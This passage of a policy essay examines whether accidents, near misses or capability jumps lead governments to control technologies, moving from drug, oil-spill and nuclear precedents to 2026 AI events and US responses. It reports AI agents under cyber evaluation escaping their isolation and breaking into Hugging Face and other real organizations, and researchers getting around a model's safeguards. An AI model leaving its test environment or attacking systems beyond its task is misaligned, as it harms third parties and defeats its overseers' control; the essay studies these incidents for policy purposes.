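Carpenter and Sin quote the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg's description of a "tragedy narrative", in which public outcry over a dramatic event pushes politicians to regulate. This leaves out a step, because somebody first has to explain why the event happened. The elixir deaths could easily have been blamed on one chemist's mistake. Massengill's owner denied responsibility and said nobody could have foreseen the results. The company paid $26,100 in fines for misbranding, and the matter might have ended there.

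Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, blamed the law instead. He said such deaths would continue as long as manufacturers could sell new and relatively untried drugs at will, and he listed other medicines that had already killed or blinded people. In November 1937 the Senate asked the Department of Agriculture, which then included the FDA, for a full account. Gaw (2015), in *Drugs that will take little lives*, describes how the department's report presented the deaths as an avoidable tragedy that called for a change in the law. It included a mother's letter to Roosevelt about the death of her six-year-old daughter, Joan, along with the girl's photograph.

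Legislators then added a section requiring manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. A manufacturer could begin sales after 60 days unless the agency objected. *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) says this turned the FDA from an agency that mainly confiscated bad drugs into one that increasingly reviewed new ones.

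The deaths probably only hastened most of the 1938 law, since the Senate had passed a bill before they happened. They are much more likely to have caused the safety review, which legislators added afterwards in response. A disaster can therefore hasten one part of a law and cause another.

A 1979 essay on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticizes legislators for treating specific accidents as general problems. After one company used a toxic solvent, Congress decided that the problem was the safety of all medicines. The criticism is fair as a description, since banning the solvent would have prevented the deaths it caused, but a ban would not have protected people from the next untested drug.

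Thalidomide, a sedative, caused thousands of birth defects in Europe and Australia. Frances Kelsey, who as a student had helped with the animal tests on Elixir Sulfanilamide, reviewed thalidomide for the FDA and kept it off the American market. For the United States this was largely a near miss, but Congress still responded in 1962 by passing a drug bill that was already pending and only partly addressed the danger. The bill's best-known new requirement, proof that a drug works, would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

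### Comparing kinds of disaster

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States by tracking news coverage and testimony to Congress. Hurricanes did great damage, but witnesses at hearings talked mostly about relief. After earthquakes they talked more about preventing damage next time. Birkland thought this was because earthquakes, unlike hurricanes, had an organized group of scientists and engineers with proposals to promote.

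Organized groups took opposing sides on oil spills, and the spills produced pictures that were hard to dispute. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had already been arguing about liability for oil spills for about 14 years, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill. The Act also required new tankers to have double hulls.

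The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was harder to interpret. Part of the reactor core melted, but little radiation escaped. Opponents of nuclear power saw proof that a disaster was possible, while the industry could say that the containment building had worked. Congress did not resolve the argument, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used legal powers it already had to impose many new safety requirements on existing plants.

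Birkland studied only four kinds of hazard, and he relied on testimony, which measures what Congress discusses rather than what it enacts. His work is better evidence that advocates are needed after a disaster than that they will succeed in getting a law passed.

In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin measured both discussion and laws. They collected more than 20,000 firearm bills from the 50 US states over about 25 years and compared states that had just had a mass shooting with states that had not, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. A mass shooting increased the number of firearm bills in the state by 15 percent over the following year. The increase was larger when a shooting received more media coverage. Per death, mass shootings led to about 66 times as many bills as other gun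 homicides, which strongly supports the idea that officials respond to what they notice.

In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Under Democratic control, shootings had no significant effect on enacted laws. Shootings also had no significant effect on the number of enacted laws that tightened restrictions. A Republican legislator might believe that more armed citizens would have stopped the gunman, and so sincerely propose a looser law as the remedy.

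Guns divide American parties more than most technologies do, and much more neatly than AI did in 2026, so the result may not fully apply to other technologies. Still, the study shows that we can't assume an accident pushes policy towards more control. An accident gives people in power a reason to act, and they tend to choose policies they already favoured.

### Why near misses reassure people

A near miss should in principle be nearly as useful as a disaster, because it reveals the same fault without the harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people treat it that way. Participants read about a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third it succeeded only because a serious fault happened to do no damage. The manager made the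 same decisions in all three, but participants rated him about as highly after the near miss as after the ordinary success, and much lower after the failure.

In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to keep driving a Mars rover when a severe sandstorm was almost certain. They knew that such a storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. Some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed, and about three quarters of this group drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

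Some of this confidence may be reasonable. A rover with a 40 percent chance of failing in each storm would survive three storms only about a fifth of the time, so a good record is some evidence that the official risk estimate is too high. But this evidence is hardly enough to justify such a large difference in behaviour, and it could not excuse the spacecraft manager, because participants knew the manager had been lucky.

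A near miss can also have the opposite effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that people became more cautious when the description drew attention to how close the harm had come. People who heard only that a hurricane had spared a house felt safer, while those who heard about an obvious sign of a narrow escape were more willing to protect themselves. All these experiments tested individuals judging invented cases, so the results may not apply to legislatures. But legislators also read descriptions of events they did not see, often written by people with an interest in making the danger seem larger or smaller.

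### Chatham House's four conditions

In 2026, Chatham House, a London policy institute, applied similar reasoning to a future AI crisis. Its researchers compared three past crises and concluded that the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 had worked because four conditions held at once. The crisis harmed all the major economies, suitable institutions already existed, people understood the cause, and a few officials had enough authority to act quickly. Governments could then agree to make banks hold more capital and to supervise them more closely.

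They contrast this with Covid-19, which officially killed more than 7 million people. Governments disagreed about where the virus came from, many citizens distrusted the experts, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice. The pandemic led to few lasting international arrangements for handling the next one. The third case is the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, which infected more than 200,000 computers within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then centralized its response to cyberattacks, but little new international control followed because no international body was responsible for the problem.

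Three cases are too few to show that all four conditions are necessary, and the researchers chose them for their variety. The conditions are also meant for international agreements. A single government can regulate its own companies without waiting for harm to spread evenly around the world. Still, given how little Covid-19 changed, the comparison makes it hard to believe that a large enough disaster will automatically bring control. At a conference in June 2026, Simon MacDougall of the software company ZoomInfo similarly observed that the biggest event does not always drive new regulation. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that he put more weight on timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine.

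### The AI incidents of 2026

The first serious test came a month later. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for programmers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were being evaluated on their cyberattack skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

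On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. The Associated Press later reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

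The intrusions damaged the organizations involved, but nobody is known to have been hurt. They were small accidents, and also near misses for something larger, such as an attack on a hospital or a power grid. One can accurately describe the Hugging Face attack as a failure that the company found and contained, or as several hundred agents joining in a crime that nobody had asked them to commit. Tinsley and Dillon's evidence suggests that these descriptions would give readers quite different ideas of how worried to be.

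OpenAI treated its incidents as failures. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August and announced a wider pause in late September. These were serious steps for a company racing its rivals, but OpenAI could end them when it chose, so they did not amount to state control.

### What the US government did

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have caused the investigation. It may still have changed what the investigators ask about. The FTC can demand documents and sue over deceptive practices, but it has no general power to license AI models.

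Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in early September in direct response to the Hugging Face breach. A congressional committee can subpoena reluctant witnesses and force the release of information, but only a new statute would restrict what OpenAI may build.

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, which Trump told federal agencies to adopt the same day.) According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models hack into other systems, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it.

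These promises address the July incidents quite closely. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that concern about AI had grown after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had hacked other companies. There were other pressures that month, including anger over data centers before the midterms and a public call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development. The breaches probably explain what the companies promised better than they explain why Trump wanted an agreement.

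The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026). Breaking it could still have legal consequences. A company that publicly promises an audit and does not have one may face a claim for deceptive practices or, if its shares trade publicly, for misleading investors. Arnold & Porter also point out that courts and insurers may come to treat the promises as the normal standard of care. The Accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

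Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders include the chairman of the FTC, which was investigating several of the Accord's signatories. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the announcement that gave the group power to enforce the Accord. The group's stated purpose was to keep the United States ahead in AI.

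The Force held its first meeting in mid-October. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), a report on a conservative news site, the Force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. It had 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should have in regulation, so its recommendation is due in about February 2027.

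The Justice Department created its own task force on November 5. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force will target foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters who misuse American AI. Prosecutors have real power over such people, but in July the developers' own agents did the hacking, with no foreign state or criminal behind them.

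On December 3, administration officials met the companies to set dates for the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. They also agreed to set minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and to "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept its word. But each company will hire its own auditor, much as boat owners paid the boiler inspectors of 1838.

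| Date in 2026 | Federal action | Could it bind a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 to 30 | Export restrictions on two Anthropic models | Yes, but the government lifted them before the Hugging Face attack |
| Confirmed September 30 | FTC investigation | It can compel evidence and lead to a lawsuit |
| September | Senator Hawley's inquiry | It can seek evidence but cannot restrict a model |
| September 29 | White House Accord | No, though breaking a public promise may lead to a lawsuit |
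| October 4 | Super Intelligence Force | No stated power to do so |
| November 5 | Justice Department task force | It can use existing criminal law, mainly against misuse by others |
| December 3 | Dates for carrying out the Accord | No |

The Hugging Face attack had led to no new binding federal control on frontier AI by early December, nearly five months later. The only federal order that took frontier models off the market in 2026 came before the attack. On June 12, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The restriction applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The department lifted it on June 30, 11 days before the attack began.

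### Which explanation fits

AI was a prominent issue in the November elections, so low attention does not explain the lack of control very well. Industry resistance explains less than it usually would, because OpenAI was publicly asking for mandatory rules by September. There was little doubt about what had happened at Hugging Face, but people disagreed about whether it was a sign of something much worse, and officials could reasonably say they were still uncertain about that.

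The lack of legal power explains more. No federal agency had the power over AI developers that nuclear regulators used after Three Mile Island, so binding control of how companies test their agents would probably have needed a new law. The June order shows that the government had some power, but export law covers access by foreigners. It would have been an awkward tool for making a company isolate its own agents properly, especially once OpenAI had contained them.

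The gap also lasted because the president did not want to fill it. El Cronista reports that Trump ruled out federal AI regulation even though some industry leaders had asked for it, and according to Hindustan Times he had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". Concentrated authority, one of Chatham House's conditions, was arguably present, since Trump could summon six of the world's most powerful companies to lunch and get their signatures. He used that authority to get a voluntary agreement, just as he had preferred voluntary reviews in June.

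This resembles the mass-shooting results more than the elixir case. The incidents led to inquiries, task forces and promises, and the people in power decided how much of this would be binding. In 1938 Roosevelt wanted a stronger drug law, and the FDA could clearly explain why the old one had failed. A similar explanation was available in 2026, but the president did not accept it.

It is too early to conclude that the AI incidents changed nothing in law. Congress acted ten weeks after the *Moselle* exploded, about eight months after the elixir deaths, and 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. In the steamboat and drug cases, the Senate had passed a bill before the disaster. In December 2026, members of Congress were still arguing over which AI proposal to take up.

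## Can a visible jump in capability bring control without an accident?

In June 2026 the US government forced a company to take two AI models offline. The public knew of no AI accident at that point, but the newest models had become better at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Hugging Face attack a month later led to no new binding federal control on frontier AI. A capability jump may therefore bring control when accidents don't, although governments have often responded to such jumps by trying to build the same technology faster.

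### Fear of the technology and fear of a rival

Some people who want to slow AI development think that steamboats and medicines are misleading precedents. Boiler explosions killed passengers, but senators who had ignored the danger usually survived and stayed in office. An AI system that escaped human control could kill or overthrow political leaders themselves. They argue that once leaders understood this, they would treat the threat like a possible war and would not wait for deaths before acting. Leaders would not need voters to alert them to the problem, and they would have little patience with lobbyists.

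Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a state taking control of a technology before an accident. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium that October. By 1942 the government was directing nearly all American work on nuclear fission, three years before the first explosion.

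But Roosevelt took control to get the bomb before Germany did. The Atomic Energy Act, which made the government the owner of almost all fissile material, did not become law until August 1946, a year after atomic bombs destroyed two cities. That summer the United States proposed that an international authority own the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first. Both governments kept developing nuclear weapons while saying they wanted to abolish them.

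A made-up example shows why frightened leaders may still speed up. Suppose we and a rival country each choose whether to race or slow down, and whichever country falls behind loses 100. The chance that the rival gets ahead is 50 percent if both make the same choice, 80 percent if only we slow down and 20 percent if only we race. The chance of an accident that ruins both countries is 20 percent if both race, 15 percent if one does and 5 percent if neither does. The table gives our expected loss.

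| Our choice | Accident costs 100: rival races | Accident costs 100: rival slows | Accident costs 1,000: rival races | Accident costs 1,000: rival slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | **70** | **35** | 250 | 170 |
| Slow down | 95 | 55 | **230** | **100** |

If an accident is no worse than falling behind, a country should race whatever its rival does, even though both would do better if both slowed down. If an accident is ten times worse, the country should slow down even if its rival doesn't. If the harm from an accident is between 300 and 600, the best choice is to copy the rival, and an agreement would be easiest to keep in this range. Fear therefore leads to restraint only if leaders fear the technology much more than they fear the other country. Most of the historical evidence concerns leaders who feared the other country.

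### Sputnik, 1957

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. The launch hurt nobody, but a rocket that could put a satellite in orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. The Soviets launched a much heavier satellite on November 3, and the first American attempt to launch one exploded on the launch pad in front of television cameras on December 6.

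Within a year the United States had created two new agencies and passed an education law to help it catch up. The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency on February 7, 1958, to run ambitious military research. President Dwight Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, the civilian space agency, on July 29, and NASA opened on October 1. On September 2 he signed the National Defense Education Act, which funded student loans and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

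None of this limited what anyone could launch. The government took charge of civilian space flight by running it, and did so to move faster. The Outer Space Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, came in 1967, almost ten years after Sputnik. It counts as anticipatory control because no country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit before then. But both sides could already reach each other with missiles based on land and in submarines, so they gave up little by agreeing to the ban.

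Unlike the AI cases, Sputnik was a Soviet achievement, so Congress could not regulate it. When the jump comes from a domestic company, the government can control the technology, and fear of a rival can be a reason to restrict it as well as to develop it.

### ChatGPT and the order of October 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Eleven months later, on October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI, with no AI disaster in between. The order is hard to imagine without ChatGPT, though OpenAI's release of a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023 and prominent researchers' warnings of catastrophe also contributed.

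The order's binding part, which relied on the Defense Production Act, applied to companies that trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. They had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model from theft, who held its weights and how it had performed in safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 calculations a second had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would need about 12 days to reach 10^26 calculations, so officials could learn from the cluster reports who would soon be able to train a model covered by the order.

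This was the mildest kind of anticipatory control, because officials could learn about a dangerous model but could not stop it. It also lasted less than 15 months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes another order that month, in which he told senior officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced models. Few people worked on the reporting requirements, which rested on an executive order, so a later president could remove them with another order.

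### Mythos in Washington

By June 2026 the administration had become more cautious, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the model could find unknown flaws even in programs that human experts had examined for decades, and could on its own combine several flaws into a complete attack. Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools. The company later added about 40 more software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

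Officials took this seriously before any attack on a bank. After the urgent April meeting with Wall Street's leaders, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent grew impatient with the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who he thought was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system, according to E&E News. Even David Sacks, the adviser who later helped to stop the first version of the June order on frontier models, accepted that the alarm had some basis. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". This warning was harder to dismiss than one from Anthropic's critics because it came from the company selling the product.

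Trust between Anthropic and the security agencies then broke down. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, that would also get Mythos, and the administration approved the list. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A person close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off one such company when the government asked. By early June, before the public had access to any model of this kind, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls.

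### June 9 to July 1, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that officials had not objected.

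On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else when he mentioned that his researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The officials sent him to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

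Accounts of what happened on Friday, June 12, conflict. An administration official said the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Nobody disputes that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived shortly after 5 p.m. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers worldwide.

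Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks reached an impasse on Tuesday, June 16. On Thursday, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a dozen questions about his legal authority and evidence. On June 23, Legion, a start-up whose software for lawyers used Fable, sued the government, The Star reported.

Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and to let its foreign employees use it. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable became available to the public again on July 1.

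### How a rule about foreigners stopped service for everyone

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. Normally the government publishes a list of goods and technologies that a company needs a licence to export, and it consults other departments and often the public before changing the list. With an is-informed letter, the government skips these steps and privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, and a company that exports without the licence risks civil and criminal penalties.

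The government has mostly used these letters for computer chips. In August 2022, one stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without permission, and general rules followed in October. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the letters often come before wider restrictions. They usually concern particular buyers, but Lutnick's covered every foreign national.

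The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as sending it to his home country. The rule exempts citizens and permanent residents, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them among its users. Many customers also reached the model through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the order could apply wherever a program automatically passed a foreign employee's request to the model. Because the order took effect immediately, the company could comply only by cutting everyone off.

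The result was in effect a stop order, but it had gaps. The letter did not forbid Anthropic to train a more capable model with American staff, and the company could have kept selling Fable to Americans if it had been able to check nationality.

### Doubts about the law

The main legal question is whether someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export. The user never gets the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software much like a service, which export law does not cover. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests members thought the law did not already cover it.

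The letter cited two powers that fit the case awkwardly. One concerns exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for denying a Canadian access to a model. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that law requires. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a model with ordinary software that companies distribute only in machine-readable form. Export law does not treat giving such software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes work out the original code from it. By analogy, access to a model should not count as an export just because a rival could copy the model by asking it enough questions.

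In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published before the letter became public, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework plausible. The weights are clearly technology, and a model's answer might be too, if it contains information needed for a cyberattack tool that export law already covers. But that would justify controlling only the dangerous answers. A ban on all foreign access would need proof that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

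The order would probably have been vulnerable in court, at least as it applied to ordinary users. It was withdrawn a week after Legion sued, which left a judge little reason to rule on it.

### What each side said

Sacks said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that officials had then acted reluctantly. He said the company had put a consumer product ahead of safety. Another person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios about a "lack of seriousness" and said that a quick pause would have avoided the order.

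Anthropic said that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could produce the same results. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The company still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

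Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic on the facts. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it, though Anthropic had shown her the report. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the order. The government never published its evidence, and the weakness looks minor from what is public. Officials may reasonably have worried that others would find worse ones, given that Amazon had needed only two days, but that worry applies to every model with safeguards, and Lutnick's letter named only Anthropic's.

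Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments had conducted no formal review, and said that none was necessary. The timing strongly suggests that Jassy's warning mattered. Probably the security agencies had wanted controls for weeks, and the warning gave them a chance to get them.

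### Why the order was possible, and why it was short

The order was anticipatory, because officials wanted to prevent foreign cyberattacks that used the model and nobody had reported a serious one. The capability jump alone was not enough. The letter came two months after Mythos's debut, and officials acted only after a report about failing safeguards. But without the jump, such a report would have gone to Anthropic's engineers and probably no further. People had been finding ways around chatbots' safeguards for years without any government recalling a model.

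Most of the usual obstacles were weak that week. The Treasury secretary was already paying attention, so the government didn't need public alarm to prompt it. Industry was divided, and the warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors. Officials could also expect less blame than usual, because the company had called its own technology too dangerous for general release. A security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) said that a government will eventually believe a firm that describes its product as a munition often enough.

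Officials acted despite the other two obstacles. They disagreed with the experts about how dangerous Fable was, and their legal authority was doubtful. It was enough because Anthropic complied within hours, long before any court could rule. This counts against the view that governments act late mainly because they lack legal authority, although the order may have been short partly because that authority was weak.

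The harm the order caused was probably a bigger reason for withdrawing it. Anthropic was worth $965 billion and said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, many of whom noticed at once that it had gone. Allied governments and companies lost a tool they used for defence, and critics said the order helped China. Anthropic also offered concessions, which it set out in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It trained a new safeguard and promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to help with testing and quick reports of serious weaknesses. Because the order was a letter, officials could easily withdraw it, accept these promises and declare the problem solved.

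An official told Axios that the order covered only Anthropic because no other model had reached Mythos's level. Others suspected revenge, since Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But hostility doesn't seem to have been the only reason, because the administration also asked OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House, to restrict its new GPT-5.6 models. On June 26 OpenAI limited them to about 20 government-approved customers. Altman said he didn't mind the testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. OpenAI released the models publicly about two weeks later. Hostility may still explain why the administration only asked OpenAI but gave Anthropic an order and 90 minutes to comply.

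The effect on other companies may have outlasted the order. Sacks and his allies had argued in May that developers would not dare release a model without clearance, even if review was voluntary. They were largely right, but only after the government had shown what could happen to a company that refused. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

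China's government seems to have drawn a similar conclusion from Mythos. The Indian Express' *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* reports that Chinese officials feared the United States would use the model against them and discussed limiting foreign access to China's own best models. Neither government was trying to stop the technology. Klare notes that Trump presented both of his June directives on AI as ways to speed up its adoption. The jump led each government to consider keeping its best models from the other, as we should expect if their leaders feared the rival country more than the technology.

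### The response to GPT-6 Astra

Two months after the order ended, a more capable model gave the government another chance to act. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it slowed the release. On September 1 *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, which OpenAI had never given a model before. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without step-by-step human direction.

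The government's public response was a voluntary review. By early August officials had finished the testing framework required by the June order on frontier models, and Astra went through a review before release. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman called it a "productive process" in an onstage conference interview with Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic. No binding order against Astra has become public. OpenAI itself decided to limit the most powerful cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It began releasing the model on September 3. In November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and repairing software flaws. CyberScoop reported that this model had stricter protections against misuse.

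This may be evidence that the June order worked. OpenAI cooperated early and restricted the model itself, so the government had no need to force it. The letter to Anthropic had made the alternative clear, and if that threat was enough, the lack of an order against OpenAI doesn't show that the government had no influence. But OpenAI's own safety rules already required stronger safeguards at this rating, and it had commercial reasons to avoid blame for a bank theft carried out by its model. Officials also had little wish to regulate. In August the White House was planning to secure AI "without writing new rules", in the words of a CyberScoop headline. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that it had also left open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, out of its voluntary tests.

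That exclusion matters because the method used in June depends on the company being able to switch its model off. The R Street Institute objected that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Anthropic's servers turned out to be one, since the company withdrew Fable worldwide in about five hours. If a developer had published the weights of a model with the same abilities, the same letter from Lutnick could not have recalled them.

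## What could bring control of frontier AI before a disaster

Each of the five explanations for late control suggests a condition for early control. Voters and officials have to be paying attention, an agency needs the legal power to act, and industry has to be too divided or too worried to stop it. Officials must also be able to survive a false alarm politically, and they need evidence good enough to justify acting. By December 2026, the United States clearly met only the first condition.

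### How close the United States is

What officials lack most is legal power. The June order that took two Anthropic models offline worked because the company obeyed a legally doubtful letter within hours, and officials cannot count on such quick compliance again. LawAI, a legal research institute, complained, apparently about this order, that officials had scrambled to use powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind". It wanted Congress to pass a proper law as soon as possible.

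Industry still resists regulation, but it has been losing. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In May 2026 the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. CCIA argues that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which CCIA's own economist assumed, so the figure deserves little weight.

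The White House may now be a bigger obstacle to controlling frontier AI than the companies are. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wrote a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a state House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

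To pass a law the president opposes, Congress must override his veto, which takes two thirds of each house. The November results that Lau and colleagues report give Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto, and four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that Democrats disagree about licensing and liability. It suggests that supporters of an AI bill may have to attach it to one that Congress must pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill.

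The conditions about blame and evidence are partly met. Voters are angry enough about AI that an official who stopped a model would have more support than in 2023, but the June order showed how many customers notice immediately when that happens. The Hugging Face attack proved that AI agents can leave a test and break into a real company, but not that they could kill anyone, and AI companies still hold most of the evidence about that. A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members from both parties, plans to investigate the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on its response. This could be useful, because the explanation of what caused the elixir deaths of 1937 shaped the law that followed.

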